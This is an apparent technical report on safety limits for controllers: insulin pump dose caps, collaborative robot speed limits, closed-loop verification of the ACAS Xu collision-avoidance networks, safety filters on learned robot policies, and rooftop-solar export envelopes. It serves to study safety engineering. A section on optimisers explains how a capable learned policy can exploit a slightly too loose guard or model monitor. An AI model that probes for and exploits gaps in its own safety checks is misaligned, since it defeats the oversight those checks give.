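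The error also depends on who wears the sensor. It averaged 9.1 per cent in that study but 24.1 per cent in *Inpatient continuous glucose monitoring halves the risk of hypoglycemia*, which covered hospital patients whose bodies make too much insulin. The sensors tended to read too high, which is the dangerous kind of error for a dose limit. These patients would not wear an insulin pump, but the difference shows that an error bound from one group may not hold for another.

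The weakest number in the table is probably the 30 for exercise. *Exercise in type 1 diabetes* analysed 428,058 exercise sessions by 3,248 app users. Aerobic exercise other than walking lowered glucose by an average of 26 mg/dL, with a standard deviation of 18, so 30 is close to a typical drop. Allowing for two standard deviations would raise d to about 62 and lower the dose limit to 0.1 units, even before subtracting B. That might be too strict. Many of these people presumably had insulin active while they exercised, so d and B would partly count the same effect twice.

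No sensor in the pump measures B. The software calculates it from the dose log and an assumed curve for how insulin wears off. *Dynamic Insulin Basal Needs Estimation and Parameters Adjustment in Type 1 Diabetes* points out that the calculation needs the correct curve, and that algorithms simplify by deriving one from the type of insulin and how long it acts in the patient. Suppose the wearer received 2 units two hours ago. If half of the remaining insulin acts every hour, 0.5 units are left, but if half acts every hour and a half, 0.8 units are left. At a sensitivity of 80 mg/dL per unit, that difference corresponds to more than 20 mg/dL of glucose.

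Some assumptions have no symbol in the formula. People release glucose into the blood even when they are not eating, and the pump delivers a steady background dose to balance it. The formula depends on this background dose being right. It also depends on the earlier assumptions about delivery and hand injections, and on 70 being a safe floor for this person.

### A cap that reads no glucose value

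Sensor error disappears from the calculation if the guard never reads the sensor. A fixed cap on the dose has to be safe at whatever glucose the wearer happens to have, so the lowest true starting value, G, takes the place of g − e:

U ≤ (G − d − 70)/s − B

The limit from the start of this report allows 10 units in four hours. With a sensitivity of 50, and no exercise or earlier insulin, 10 units can lower glucose by 500. Without food, the wearer would have to start above 570 to stay above 70. Anyone who chooses a limit of 10 is therefore assuming that most of the insulin will cover meals.

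*Carbohydrate Counting in Children and Adolescents with Type 1 Diabetes* gives a similar rule of thumb for estimating how much food that takes. Dividing 500 by the daily dose gives the approximate grams of carbohydrate that one unit covers, which is about 14 for somebody on 36 units a day. From a glucose of 180, the first 2.2 units bring the wearer down to the floor, and the other 7.8 need about 108 grams of carbohydrate, a large plate of pasta. So the limit relies on the wearer eating that much, at about the right time, whenever the software uses the full allowance.

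A designer who refuses to assume anything about G has to allow for a wearer who is already at 70, so the only possible cap is zero. But a cap of zero causes a different harm by withholding insulin the wearer needs. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024), in their paper on *GlucOS*, an insulin delivery system with partly verified software, note that too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days. Low glucose is therefore the more urgent danger, which is a reason to set the cap low, though not at zero.

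### What a sound bound costs

The calculation is an example of the sound overapproximation that Nora Ammann proposed in reply to critics of world models. It requires only upper bounds, 80 for the wearer's sensitivity and 40 for the sensor's error, rather than exact values. If the bounds are true, the conclusion is true, however crude they are. Ammann is right about this logic, and it answers the complaint that no model of a body can be exact.

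But widening any of the bounds reduces the permitted dose. If a wearer's sensitivity really is 50, their sensor is accurate, and they spend the afternoon on the sofa with no earlier insulin active, they could safely have 2.2 units. The allowances for sensitivity, sensor error and exercise reduce that to 0.5 units, which brings them from 180 to 155. Adding the allowance for earlier insulin reduces the dose to zero. With all the allowances, the sensor would have to read 260 before the rule permitted one unit. Doctors recommend staying between 70 and 180, because years spent above that range damage the blood vessels.

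Somebody also has to justify the width, and Venugopalan and colleagues did this unusually openly. They represented the wearer's actual glucose as a *ghost variable*, which exists in the proof but not in the running software, so they could prove properties of the body as well as the sensor reading. The proof assumes that the sensor's error stays within the bounds its manufacturer states. Anybody can see which number the argument depends on, as Ammann hoped, but the proof provides no evidence that the number is correct.

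Their system also has the kind of run-time monitor that Ammann recommends. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than the software predicts, the system stops delivering insulin, and after two hours it alerts the wearer and hands over control. This can catch a sensitivity that someone set too low, or a drop from exercise that nobody modelled. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that guarantees over short periods can be enough if a backup controller can always recover. This works less well for insulin than for a machine that can stop at once, because a dose can take up to six hours to act fully and can't be removed. Insulin already in the body keeps acting after the pump stops, and the remedy is to eat sugar, which requires the wearer to be awake and have some.

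In simulations of 21 virtual patients, Venugopalan and colleagues found that caution had a much smaller downside than the table suggests. Their guard lets a predictive controller exceed the insulin delivery of a simple, cautious one by at most three hours' worth of background insulin. Adding the guard reduced the share of time in the recommended range from 93.5 to 92.9 per cent for adults, from 85.2 to 82.4 for adolescents and from 86.6 to 85.4 for children. When they made the controller command ten times the proper dose, virtual patients spent 78 per cent of their time in range with the guard and none without it.

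The guard restricts dosing little because it does not allow for the worst case. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong prediction can still cause low glucose within the three-hour allowance, and they rely on the body's own glucose production to limit the harm. This seems a sensible compromise, and is probably better for most wearers than a limit of zero. But it provides a weaker guarantee than a sound bound would, and the support for it comes from simulations rather than logical proof.

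### A speed limit for a robot arm

Ammann's reply works much better for a robot arm that works beside people and may bump into them. The requirement is that a collision should not hurt, and the rule on commands is a maximum speed. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the limit in the main technical specification for such robots, ISO/TS 15066, from a simple picture of a collision. A mass m_R, the part of the robot's weight that a person would feel, hits a body part of mass m_H. The flesh compresses like a spring of stiffness k until both are moving at the same speed. At that moment, the flesh has absorbed this much energy of motion:

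½ · m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H) · v²

If F is the largest force the body part can take without pain, the spring can store F²/2k before it hurts. Setting the two equal gives the highest safe speed:

v = (F/√k) · √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

Zanella and colleagues removed favourable assumptions from this formula, much as in the insulin table, for a common research arm called the Panda. If the controller has data on how the arm is positioned and the person's hand is free to recoil, the speed limit for hitting the hand averages 2.2 metres per second. Replacing the exact robot mass with the specification's rough estimate reduces this to 2.0. If the hand might be trapped against something, the limit falls to 0.3. If the controller cannot identify which body part the arm might hit, the limit has to be set for the face, the most sensitive part, and is 0.1.

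So worst-case assumptions reduce the arm's speed by about 95 per cent. But at 0.1 metres per second it can still do its work, and stopping it altogether usually harms production rather than health. The remaining limit also needs very little information about the scene. It is the same wherever the person is standing and whatever they are doing, so the controller doesn't need a camera. Designers choose the robot's mass and speed, and the other numbers come from published tables.

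A safety rule slows a robot arm less when it uses more facts about the scene. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, replayed the recorded movements of six people beside a simulated arm and measured how much of its planned path the arm completed. When the arm stopped whenever anyone came within 1.17 metres, it completed 6.8 per cent. Their method tracks the person and slows the arm only when contact is possible. With it, the arm completed 82.3 per cent when every contact was treated as one that could trap the person, and 92.6 per cent when the method worked out which contacts could. The proof that this method is safe requires a bounded tracking error and delay, and a map of everything a person could be trapped against. It also assumes that no body part approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second and that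 nobody deliberately moves into a painful collision.

Even the slow arm with no camera depends on assumptions about clamping. A trapped hand cannot recoil, so it absorbs nearly all the arm's energy. Zanella and colleagues found that the specification never models this directly and may underestimate the risk. The specification's formula for clamping can also be too strict. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) tested an arm with a padded, touch-sensitive cover that triggered an emergency stop. The measured safe speed was 0.45 metres per second, while the formula gave 0.13.

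Tools matter even more, because the published thresholds are for blunt contact over about a square centimetre. Thumm and colleagues use energy limits for a trapped hand of 0.49 joules from a blunt surface but only 0.02 from a sharp corner. Since energy grows with the square of speed, the same arm holding something with a sharp corner has to move at about a fifth of the speed. A limit set for a bare arm is therefore no longer safe once somebody fits a screwdriver. Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 revision of the wider robot safety standard reflects this kind of dependence, since it now classes only particular applications as collaborative, not robots themselves.

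The thresholds rest on limited data. One main source for the limits on blunt contact is a German study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The specification generally doubles those limits for brief impacts. Applying them to a child or a frail person requires a further assumption.

There are no comparable tests of sharp objects on living people. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, dropped weights on pig claws and chicken drumsticks. They warn that heat treatment during slaughter toughens pig skin, so a limit based on these tests could be too high. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, added 1,080 collisions with pigs' feet and set each threshold at the 5th percentile of the energies that caused an injury,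 so a few injuries occurred below it. Like the sensor error of 40, such a threshold is a cautious estimate, not a strict bound. But further tests can improve it for every robot with a tool of that shape, whereas somebody has to estimate insulin sensitivity separately for each wearer.

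## Closed-loop proofs and experiments with verified command rules

The formulas for the pump and the robot arm each cover a single dose or a single collision. In use, a controller issues a series of commands, and each one changes the situation in which it chooses the next, so whether a rule on commands is enough depends on the whole closed loop. The best-studied example is a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. Researchers first proved rules about its commands, and five years later others found collisions that those rules did not prevent.

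### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft, tells a drone how to turn when another aircraft, the *intruder*, comes near. Its inputs are all symbolic: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's previous advice. Its output is one of five advisories: a weak turn to either side (1.5 degrees per second), a strong turn to either side (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", which requires no turn. The designers precomputed the best advisory for each situation and stored them in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for the computers on most aircraft. For an early prototype, they therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

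*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an algorithm for proving facts about neural networks, checked ten properties of these networks.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | Held for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
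| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Held for all |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent within a particular region of inputs | 1 each | Held |
| 7. If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| 8. If they are far apart in height and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |

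Of the 171 checks, 130 succeeded, 36 failed and 5 did not finish. The failures of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The failure of property 8 was a real fault, an input for which the network disagreed with the table. The successes are not quite certain, because the program used rounded arithmetic and its safeguards did not guarantee against rounding error.

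The ten properties are still a standard test for verification software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses them in 186 problems and allows about two minutes per problem, although some of the original checks took days.

Each property concerns a single run of a network. "Command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead" is an interface invariant on both the inputs and the command, and a verifier can prove it without any facts about how aircraft fly. The proof cannot establish where the aircraft will be a minute later, a question *Reluplex* leaves to future work. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) argued that engineers generally cannot translate a requirement such as "no collisions" into a complete specification for a network. The network's only full specification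 is usually its training data, which covers individual points. In their view, engineers have to verify the aircraft and the networks together.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for the system's full range of speeds. They altered the controller slightly so that a computer could check it exhaustively. Before each run of a network, the altered system rounds the relative position, speeds and heading to a grid, so that only finitely many inputs can occur. This is the *quantised* system. They then worked backwards from every possible collision:

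1. They divided all the collision states into small regions. A collision here means that the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. The first grid gave 1,267,200 regions.
2. For each region, they used the equations of motion to calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on each rounded state in that earlier set, and kept only the states in which the networks would really have commanded the turn that led to the collision.
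4. They repeated this, second by second, until no states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) apart, where the system is not yet active.

If every region runs out of earlier states, no encounter in the quantised system can end in a collision. If some path leads back to the starting distance, Bak and Tran replay it on the original networks without rounding. They make the grid finer and try again if the original networks avoid the collision.

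The analysis assumes that the sensors are perfect, the drone follows each advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. Real encounters are harder, but as Bak and Tran point out, a safe system should at least cope with this easier case.

The first grid produced collisions within a minute, and the original networks produced them too. In one, the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone was flying slowly and the aircraft still collided. In another, a faster intruder was approaching from behind, and the system turned the drone back into its path when the drone was already moving out of it. Properties 3 and 4 don't apply here because the intruder was not ahead.

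Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the drone's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They then proved the quantised system safe within that range by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. But the designers had trained the networks for speeds from 100 feet per second upwards, and 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 kilometres per hour, which is faster than an airliner. A drone using the original networks collided at 964.1 feet per second, just below the restricted range.

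Random testing would have missed most of this. When Bak and Tran simulated encounters with starting conditions drawn evenly from the whole operating range, each batch of 1.5 million at equal height contained about 17 collisions. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was 0.07 collisions per batch, or roughly one in 21 million simulations. In 150 million simulations at equal height, the fastest drone to collide was flying at 452.3 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 881.6. These rates do not predict accidents in real traffic, where slow drones rarely meet intruders flying at 1,000 feet per second.

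The case supports the sceptic less directly than it seems to, because nobody had claimed that the ten properties were sufficient to prevent collisions, some of them had failed, and the networks were an early prototype. But the commands of every network that *Reluplex* checked for properties 3 and 4 satisfied them, and these properties, which sound like rules a sensible engineer would write, still left many collisions possible.

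The restricted proof also supports the defender, because it establishes a sufficiency claim for a real set of networks with assumptions that fit on half a page. But it needed a world model, though only a few equations for aircraft flying straight or turning at a constant rate. It also covers less than "safe" suggests. The proof applies to the controller that rounds its inputs, so an operator would have to fly that version. It also checks for collisions only once a second, while two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second. Bak and Tran say that a known method of enlarging the regions could cover the time between checks.

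The choice of speeds matters as much as the method. An earlier closed-loop analysis of a simpler system proved safety for a drone at exactly 200 feet per second and an intruder at exactly 185, using 227 hours of computing time. Bak and Tran repeated the proof for the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds in about a minute, although those networks caused collisions at other speeds in the full range.

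### Closed-loop work in 2026

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) store a small table of corrections beside each network instead of proving anything about the networks' behaviour in flight. They compare the network with the original advisory table at every grid point and record each point where it is wrong. In flight, the system checks the corrections first and runs the network only if it finds none. In their best designs, the network is right for at least 97 per cent of points, and the network and corrections together reproduce the original table exactly.

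The exact match with the table removes one possible source of collisions, the errors introduced when the designers compressed the table. Any collision that the table itself permits remains possible. The designers derived the table from a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold, so the safety argument now depends on that model instead of on the network. The match also holds only at the grid points, and Christensen and colleagues fix the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, as in the simplified system they use.

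*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses closed-loop analysis to repair a controller as well as to judge it. It starts from a problem that affects every guard, which is that blocking the command that would cause harm in the next moment can be too late. A car doing 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 30 metres away, no command causes a crash within the next second, but it is already too late to prevent one.

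Kresse and colleagues' method follows the set of all reachable states forward until part of it touches an unsafe state, then searches for a different command at that step. If none works, it goes back one step and searches for a command there that leaves a safe way forward for one step longer, and so on towards the start. When it finds one, it changes the controller only in the small region of states concerned and checks the loop again. They used it to repair controllers in simulations of adaptive cruise control, docking, and driving a car.

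The guarantee relies on a sound overapproximation of the physics, so the certificate may be wrong if the model leaves out something the real car can do. This matters to the dispute about command rules because nobody can tell which command was the last safe one without a model of what happens afterwards.

### How a proof can succeed for the wrong reason

A faulty controller can pass a closed-loop proof even when the proof's assumptions look correct. In *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) found two ways this happens. They use a logic for *hybrid systems*, which combine software that acts in steps with physics that changes continuously, and check each proof with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

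Their example is a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. No controller can stop for an obstacle that appears directly in front of the bumper, so they assume the obstacle is always at least a braking distance ahead. The car's guard checks once a second whether full acceleration until the next check would carry the car past the obstacle. If not, it permits the acceleration.

Suppose the car is standing still, 1 metre from the obstacle. It can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and brake at 3. One second of full acceleration would carry it exactly 1 metre, so the guard permits any acceleration, and the driving software commands 1.8. After a second, the car has moved 0.9 metres and is travelling at 1.8 metres per second. It needs 0.54 metres to stop and has 0.1 metres left, so it will hit the obstacle.

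KeYmaera X nevertheless accepts a proof that the car never does. At the start of the next step, the model again applies its assumption that the obstacle is at least a braking distance away. If the obstacle has not moved, it is now too close to satisfy the assumption, so the proof discards that case and keeps only those in which the obstacle has moved far enough away. The assumption was meant to exclude impossible situations, but here it also excludes one that the faulty guard can create.

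The second error makes the guard redundant. Selvaraj and colleagues added an assumption that the driving software never requests an acceleration that would carry the car further than its braking distance in one step. The proof again succeeds, but it would also succeed without the guard, so it provides no evidence that the guard works.

They propose a test for each error. To catch the first, the engineer proves that the obstacle could have stayed still in every state that the proof treats as safe. To catch the second, the engineer removes the guard and confirms that the proof now fails. Both faulty models fail these tests. A corrected guard passes them by adding the distance needed to stop from the speed the car would reach:

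gap ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b

Here v is the current speed, a the maximum acceleration, b the braking rate and T the time between checks. In the example this comes to 1.67 metres, so the guard blocks acceleration when an obstacle is 1 metre away.

This evidence bears on Nora Ammann's argument that written assumptions are easier to audit. The faulty assumption was written in one line, and a reader who checked it against the road would probably have approved it. The error appeared only when the assumption interacted with the controller over two steps. An auditor therefore needs tests like these as well as a list of assumptions. A computer can run the tests with little effort, but they do not show that the braking rate is right for a wet road.

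### Monitoring the model as well as the commands

A run-time check can, in principle, catch a wrong braking rate. *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes two kinds of monitor that KeYmaera X can derive from a finished proof. A *controller monitor* is a guard that checks each command against the rule the proof relies on. A *model monitor* checks whether the physical system has moved as the equations predict.

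If a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 5 metres per second squared, give or take 0.5 for wind and slopes, its speed a tenth of a second later should be between 19.45 and 19.55 metres per second. If the road is icy and the brakes achieve only 1 metre per second squared, the speed will be 19.9. The controller monitor finds no violation, since the software commanded the correct braking, but the model monitor detects that the world no longer matches the model used in the proof.

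Fulton and Platzer use both monitors around software that learns by trial and error. As long as the model monitor detects no mismatch between the model and reality, the software may choose only among commands that the proof covers. Once it detects a mismatch, those commands are no longer known to be safe, so the software may choose any command. In a refined version, the software also gets a reward for returning the system to behaviour that the model predicts. In their experiments this quickly brought the system back to states that the proof covered, but they note that the safety guarantee does not hold after a mismatch unless something bounds the difference between model and reality.

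A model monitor checks assumptions about the world while the car is driving. For example, it checks ten times a second that "the brakes achieve at least 4.5", which is a real improvement over relying on an engineer's approval at design time. But the monitor detects a false assumption only after the car has begun to act on it, and on ice a cautious backup controller has the same poor brakes. It also detects only departures that show up in the measurements, so a sensor that reads wrongly but consistently could go undetected for a long time.

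### Guards on learned robots

Experiments can test the assumptions behind proofs. Many robots now run on *policies*, programs that choose commands from observations. Designers often train policies by *reinforcement learning*, in which the program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Nobody writes a trained policy's behaviour by hand, so it is attractive to add a separate guard, which roboticists usually call a *safety filter*.

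The clearest comparisons come from simulation. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated agent learned to cross a slippery floor without sliding into lava. A guard estimated the risk of each move and blocked those above a threshold of 1 per cent in one version and 0.1 per cent in another. With either guard, the agent rarely slid into the lava and learned early. Without one, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training. The guard computed the risks from a model that the software generated from the simulation, so the model was very unlikely to be wrong.

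Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Turning Safety into Competence*. Two four-legged robots play a game on a field 5.2 metres by 3 metres, each trying to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a guard against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the playing policy with the guard in place. In simulation, this method beat eight other safe reinforcement learning methods, with thousands of trials for each pairing.

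A real robot then played against a human opponent. The guarded robot dodged past the human to score and followed quick changes of direction when defending. Robots trained by the other methods ran out of the field while turning, collided with the human, or fell over during a chase. This is encouraging because the human used strategies that were absent from the robot's training. However, the other robots differed in all of their training as well as in lacking a guard, so the comparison cannot show how many failures the guard prevented. The guard was also learned, so the evidence for its reliability comes from experiments rather than a proof.

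Designers can also use the guard only during training. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a humanoid robot learned with a guard correcting its commands, then avoided obstacles and climbed real stairs with no guard running. Running without the guard saves computing time and avoids sudden corrections. But it gives up the main advantage of a command rule, that it holds however badly the policy behaves. Safety then depends on the policy continuing to behave as well as it has so far.

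*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) points out that a guard can change the behaviour of a loop that was stable without it. The robot may circle endlessly, drift away without limit, or stop short of its goal and stay there. The last is a fault of omission, since the robot obeys the rule but never arrives. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem in simulation by adjusting the controller and guard together, which makes the two less independent.

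#### Delay and model error

The command rule accounts for delay through T, the time between checks in the corrected formula for the car. Suppose a mobile robot moves at 1 metre per second, with the same acceleration and braking as the car. It needs a gap of about 0.2 metres if its guard acts 60 times a second, but about 2 metres if the guard acts 1.5 times a second, which would rule out most work near people.

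Rates this low occur in practice. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of large AI models on robot hardware, reports that one common type of policy often makes only one or two decisions a second on a robot's own computer. A faster version of one such policy raised the rate from about 1.5 to more than 60. The survey also describes policies whose heavy memory use competes with incoming sensor data, causing sudden delays that make commands miss their deadlines.

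A simple guard can run far more often than the policy it checks, which is a good practical reason to keep the two separate. But if they share a processor and memory, the policy may delay the guard, which would make the value of T in the proof wrong. The claim that the guard acts within 20 milliseconds is then an assumption about the hardware that somebody has to test under full load.

There is little evidence on model error in real robots. A useful experiment would run one policy on one robot, with and without its guard, while researchers changed the floor, the load or the delay by known amounts and counted violations, but such experiments seem to be rare. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) provides a partial substitute from simulated driving with camera-based sensing. Correcting for perception errors made 73 per cent of 45 unsafe scenarios safe,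 and the researchers attribute the remaining failures to cases that their model of those errors did not fit.

### An optimiser at the limit

The earlier worry about a pump controller that searches hard for the best average glucose applies to any rule on commands. If the rule is slightly too loose, it permits some harmful behaviour, and a capable optimiser may find it.

The argument depends on the difference between sampling and searching. At equal height, about one in 88,000 of Bak and Tran's random encounters ended in a collision, while the backward search found a collision in less than a minute. A flaw this rare is easy to miss in testing, and a controller whose choices are unrelated to it will seldom encounter it. But if a controller earns slightly more reward in the flawed situations, it will learn to bring them about, however rare they are in random sampling.

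A theorem by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, appears to contradict this. They call a guard *perfect* if every command it lets through keeps the system in a state from which it can stay safe for ever, and if the guard never changes a command that was already safe. They prove that such a guard keeps the system safe under any policy that any learning algorithm produces, and that the learner can still reach the best performance available to a safe policy. In simulated tasks they saw no violations during training.

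The theorem and the argument are compatible. The theorem assumes a perfect guard, which permits no harmful command sequence, so an optimiser has none to find, however strong it is. If the guard permits some harmful sequences, the theorem doesn't apply. The dispute about optimisers is therefore about whether the sufficiency claim is true of all commands or only of those that ordinary controllers issue.

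Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, tested a guard derived from a KeYmaera X proof in simulation. In some tasks, unsafe behaviour earned the highest reward. The guarded learner never reached an unsafe state, and it still collected much of the reward that was available safely. The proof assumes that the system locates each object to within a known error, that a safe command is always available, and that the models of the world and of the controller cover everything that can happen. The researchers call these assumptions mild, which is fair in a simulation, where the designers can make them true. The experiment therefore shows that a guard with a correct model can prevent unsafe behaviour even when that behaviour is rewarded most, but it doesn't show what happens when the model is slightly wrong.

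Oh and colleagues' advice may make that case worse. They recommend training and running a policy with the most permissive guard available, because a stricter one reduces performance. Such a guard steps in only when the next command would take the system past the point of recovery. If the model puts that point even slightly too far out, the guard acts too late, and a policy that has learned to operate near the limit will often be exposed to this error. A stricter guard would leave some room for error, like the allowances that reduced the insulin dose.

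The most direct test on hardware supports the argument. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) searched among goals that a humanoid robot's rules permitted and found some that led to collisions despite the guard, both in simulation and on a real robot. This shows that a system with mathematical guarantees can still permit harmful behaviour, and that an automated search can find it. But the search was designed to find collisions, and a policy for delivering a glass of water would find the same situations only if they helped with the delivery.

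Two other results give less direct support, by showing that a limit suited to familiar behaviour can become less reliable when the behaviour changes. Wu and colleagues observe that a policy can stay within its safety budget against the opponents it trained with but exceed it against a new one, so they trained their guard against a hostile opponent. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), which studies guards that work from camera images, reports that a guard trained on a cautious policy's data makes poor estimates when a different policy explores other states.

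Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures this effect by placing increasingly capable learners behind the same slightly too loose limit and counting the harm. Until someone does, the size of the danger is a matter of judgment. The logic is sound enough that an engineer who replaces a simple controller with a learned one shouldn't keep the old limit just because of its record, which covers only the commands the old controller issued. A search through everything the limit permits would be better evidence. For ACAS Xu, that search needed only equations for how aircraft move, but for an insulin pump it would need equations for how the wearer's body responds to insulin.

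## How operating envelopes are set and how well they hold

Bak and Tran could prove their collision-avoidance system safe only after they restricted the drone's speed. Many everyday systems depend on similar limits. Electricity companies limit how much solar power a home may export, nuclear operators limit how hard they run their fuel, and hospitals limit how fast a pump may deliver a drug. People chose these limits, usually with the help of a model, and researchers or regulators in all three fields later examined how good the choices were.

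### Export limits for rooftop solar

More than one in three Australian houses has solar panels, and at midday many send power to the local grid. To export power, a home has to raise its voltage slightly above that of the local transformer. Australian rules allow between 216 and 253 volts at a home. Higher voltages can damage appliances, and at 258 volts solar equipment disconnects itself.

Utilities have traditionally prevented this with a fixed export limit. A *dynamic operating envelope* replaces that with import and export limits that the utility recalculates for each home, often every five minutes. Each limit is an interface invariant, while the requirement is that every home's voltage stays in range and no cable or transformer overheats.

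For one home on one cable, the calculation takes a single line. Suppose the transformer supplies V₀ volts, the cable has a resistance of R ohms there and back, and the home may not exceed V volts. A home exporting P watts at V volts sends a current of P/V along the cable, and its voltage rises above the transformer's by R times that current. The highest safe export is therefore:

P = V(V − V₀)/R

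If, for example, the transformer supplies 245 volts and the cable's resistance is 0.4 ohms, the export limit is 253 × (253 − 245)/0.4 watts, or about 5.1 kilowatts. At 249 volts, the limit falls to about 2.5 kilowatts. If four homes are at the end of the cable, they have to share the limit. A home's safe export therefore depends on its neighbours and the rest of the network, which its own equipment does not measure.

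Real streets have dozens of homes spread over three *phases*, the separate live wires of the supply. Engineers work out all the voltages and currents together in a *power-flow* calculation. Ochoa, Givisiez and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Benefits of Using Operating Envelopes to Orchestrate DERs Across Australia*, describe how to set export limits with one:

1. Enter the voltage at the transformer and the power that each home without an envelope is using or producing.
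2. Set every home that has an envelope to its maximum export, such as 10 kilowatts.
3. Calculate the voltages and currents throughout the street.
4. If any of them breaks a limit, reduce the exports of the homes with envelopes by 1 kilowatt each and calculate again.
5. When nothing breaks a limit, send each home its export figure as its envelope, then start again for the next five minutes.

Each home's limit depends on both physics and the utility's choice between larger total exports and equal treatment. In one simulated case, reducing only the exports of the worst-placed homes allowed 322 kilowatts in total, while reducing every home's exports equally allowed 270.

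The limits also depend on the equations used to calculate them. Many researchers simplify these equations by ignoring the power that cables lose as heat. In a small example from *Allocation of Dynamic Operating Envelopes in Radial Distribution Networks* (de Carvalho, Capitanescu and colleagues, 2026), the simplified equations gave an import limit of 32.8 kilowatts, about 8 per cent above the 30.4 given by the full equations. For exports, the simplified equations gave a limit of 67.1 kilowatts instead of 70.9, which is safe but stricter than necessary.

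Leaving out a whole constraint has a far larger effect. In *The Importance of Technical Distribution Network Limits in Dynamic Operating Envelopes*, Antić, Geth and Capuder (2023) calculated the highest total export for a Croatian network and an Australian one. When they ignored the current limits of cables and transformers, the permitted daily export rose about tenfold in the Croatian network and nearly thirteenfold in the Australian one. The optimiser kept every home's voltage in range by using large flows of *reactive power*, which shifts voltage without delivering energy, but the currents grew to several times what the network could carry. An optimiser that sets limits can therefore exploit a missing constraint, just as one that chooses commands can.

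Even a correct calculation covers only the case where every home exports exactly its limit. Moring, Jang and colleagues point out in *Nodal Operating Envelopes vs. Network-wide Constraints* that smaller exports are safe only if the voltages always move in one direction as a home's power changes. Engineers can prove this for simplified equations, and it usually holds in practice, but the full equations do not guarantee it. The phases affect one another, so a home that exports less than its allowance can sometimes raise the voltage on another phase. *Voltage Sensitivity-Based Fair Allocation of Operating Envelopes in Distribution Networks* (2026) therefore offers no formal guarantee when homes choose their power independently within their envelopes. The street as a whole could break the requirement even if every home obeyed its own rule, although Ochoa and colleagues doubt that this would happen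 often enough to matter.

### What utilities know about their networks

Ochoa and colleagues surveyed all 16 Australian distribution companies. About three-quarters had some form of electrical model that included the low-voltage wires in the street, but most of these models had not been fully validated. Envelopes calculated from an unvalidated model might fail to prevent problems or might restrict customers unnecessarily. No company had everything it needed to run the full calculation routinely. Low-voltage wires used to carry power only outwards to homes, so utilities presumably had little reason to map them in detail.

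Records also go out of date. *Fixed-Time Voltage Regulation in Distribution Networks with Impedance Awareness* (2026) lists ageing, degradation and heating as reasons why data on a network's resistance are often missing or old. In the earlier example, an extra tenth of an ohm would raise the home's voltage to nearly 255 volts when it exported its full 5.1 kilowatts.

Mistakes about phases can cause larger errors. *Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) tested both kinds of mistake on a simulated street and found that putting customers on the wrong phase distorted the voltage estimates most. This makes sense because a wrong resistance changes the size of an effect, while a wrong phase puts it on a different wire. If the home in the example is actually on a phase where the transformer already supplies 251 volts, its safe export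 is 1.3 kilowatts instead of 5.1.

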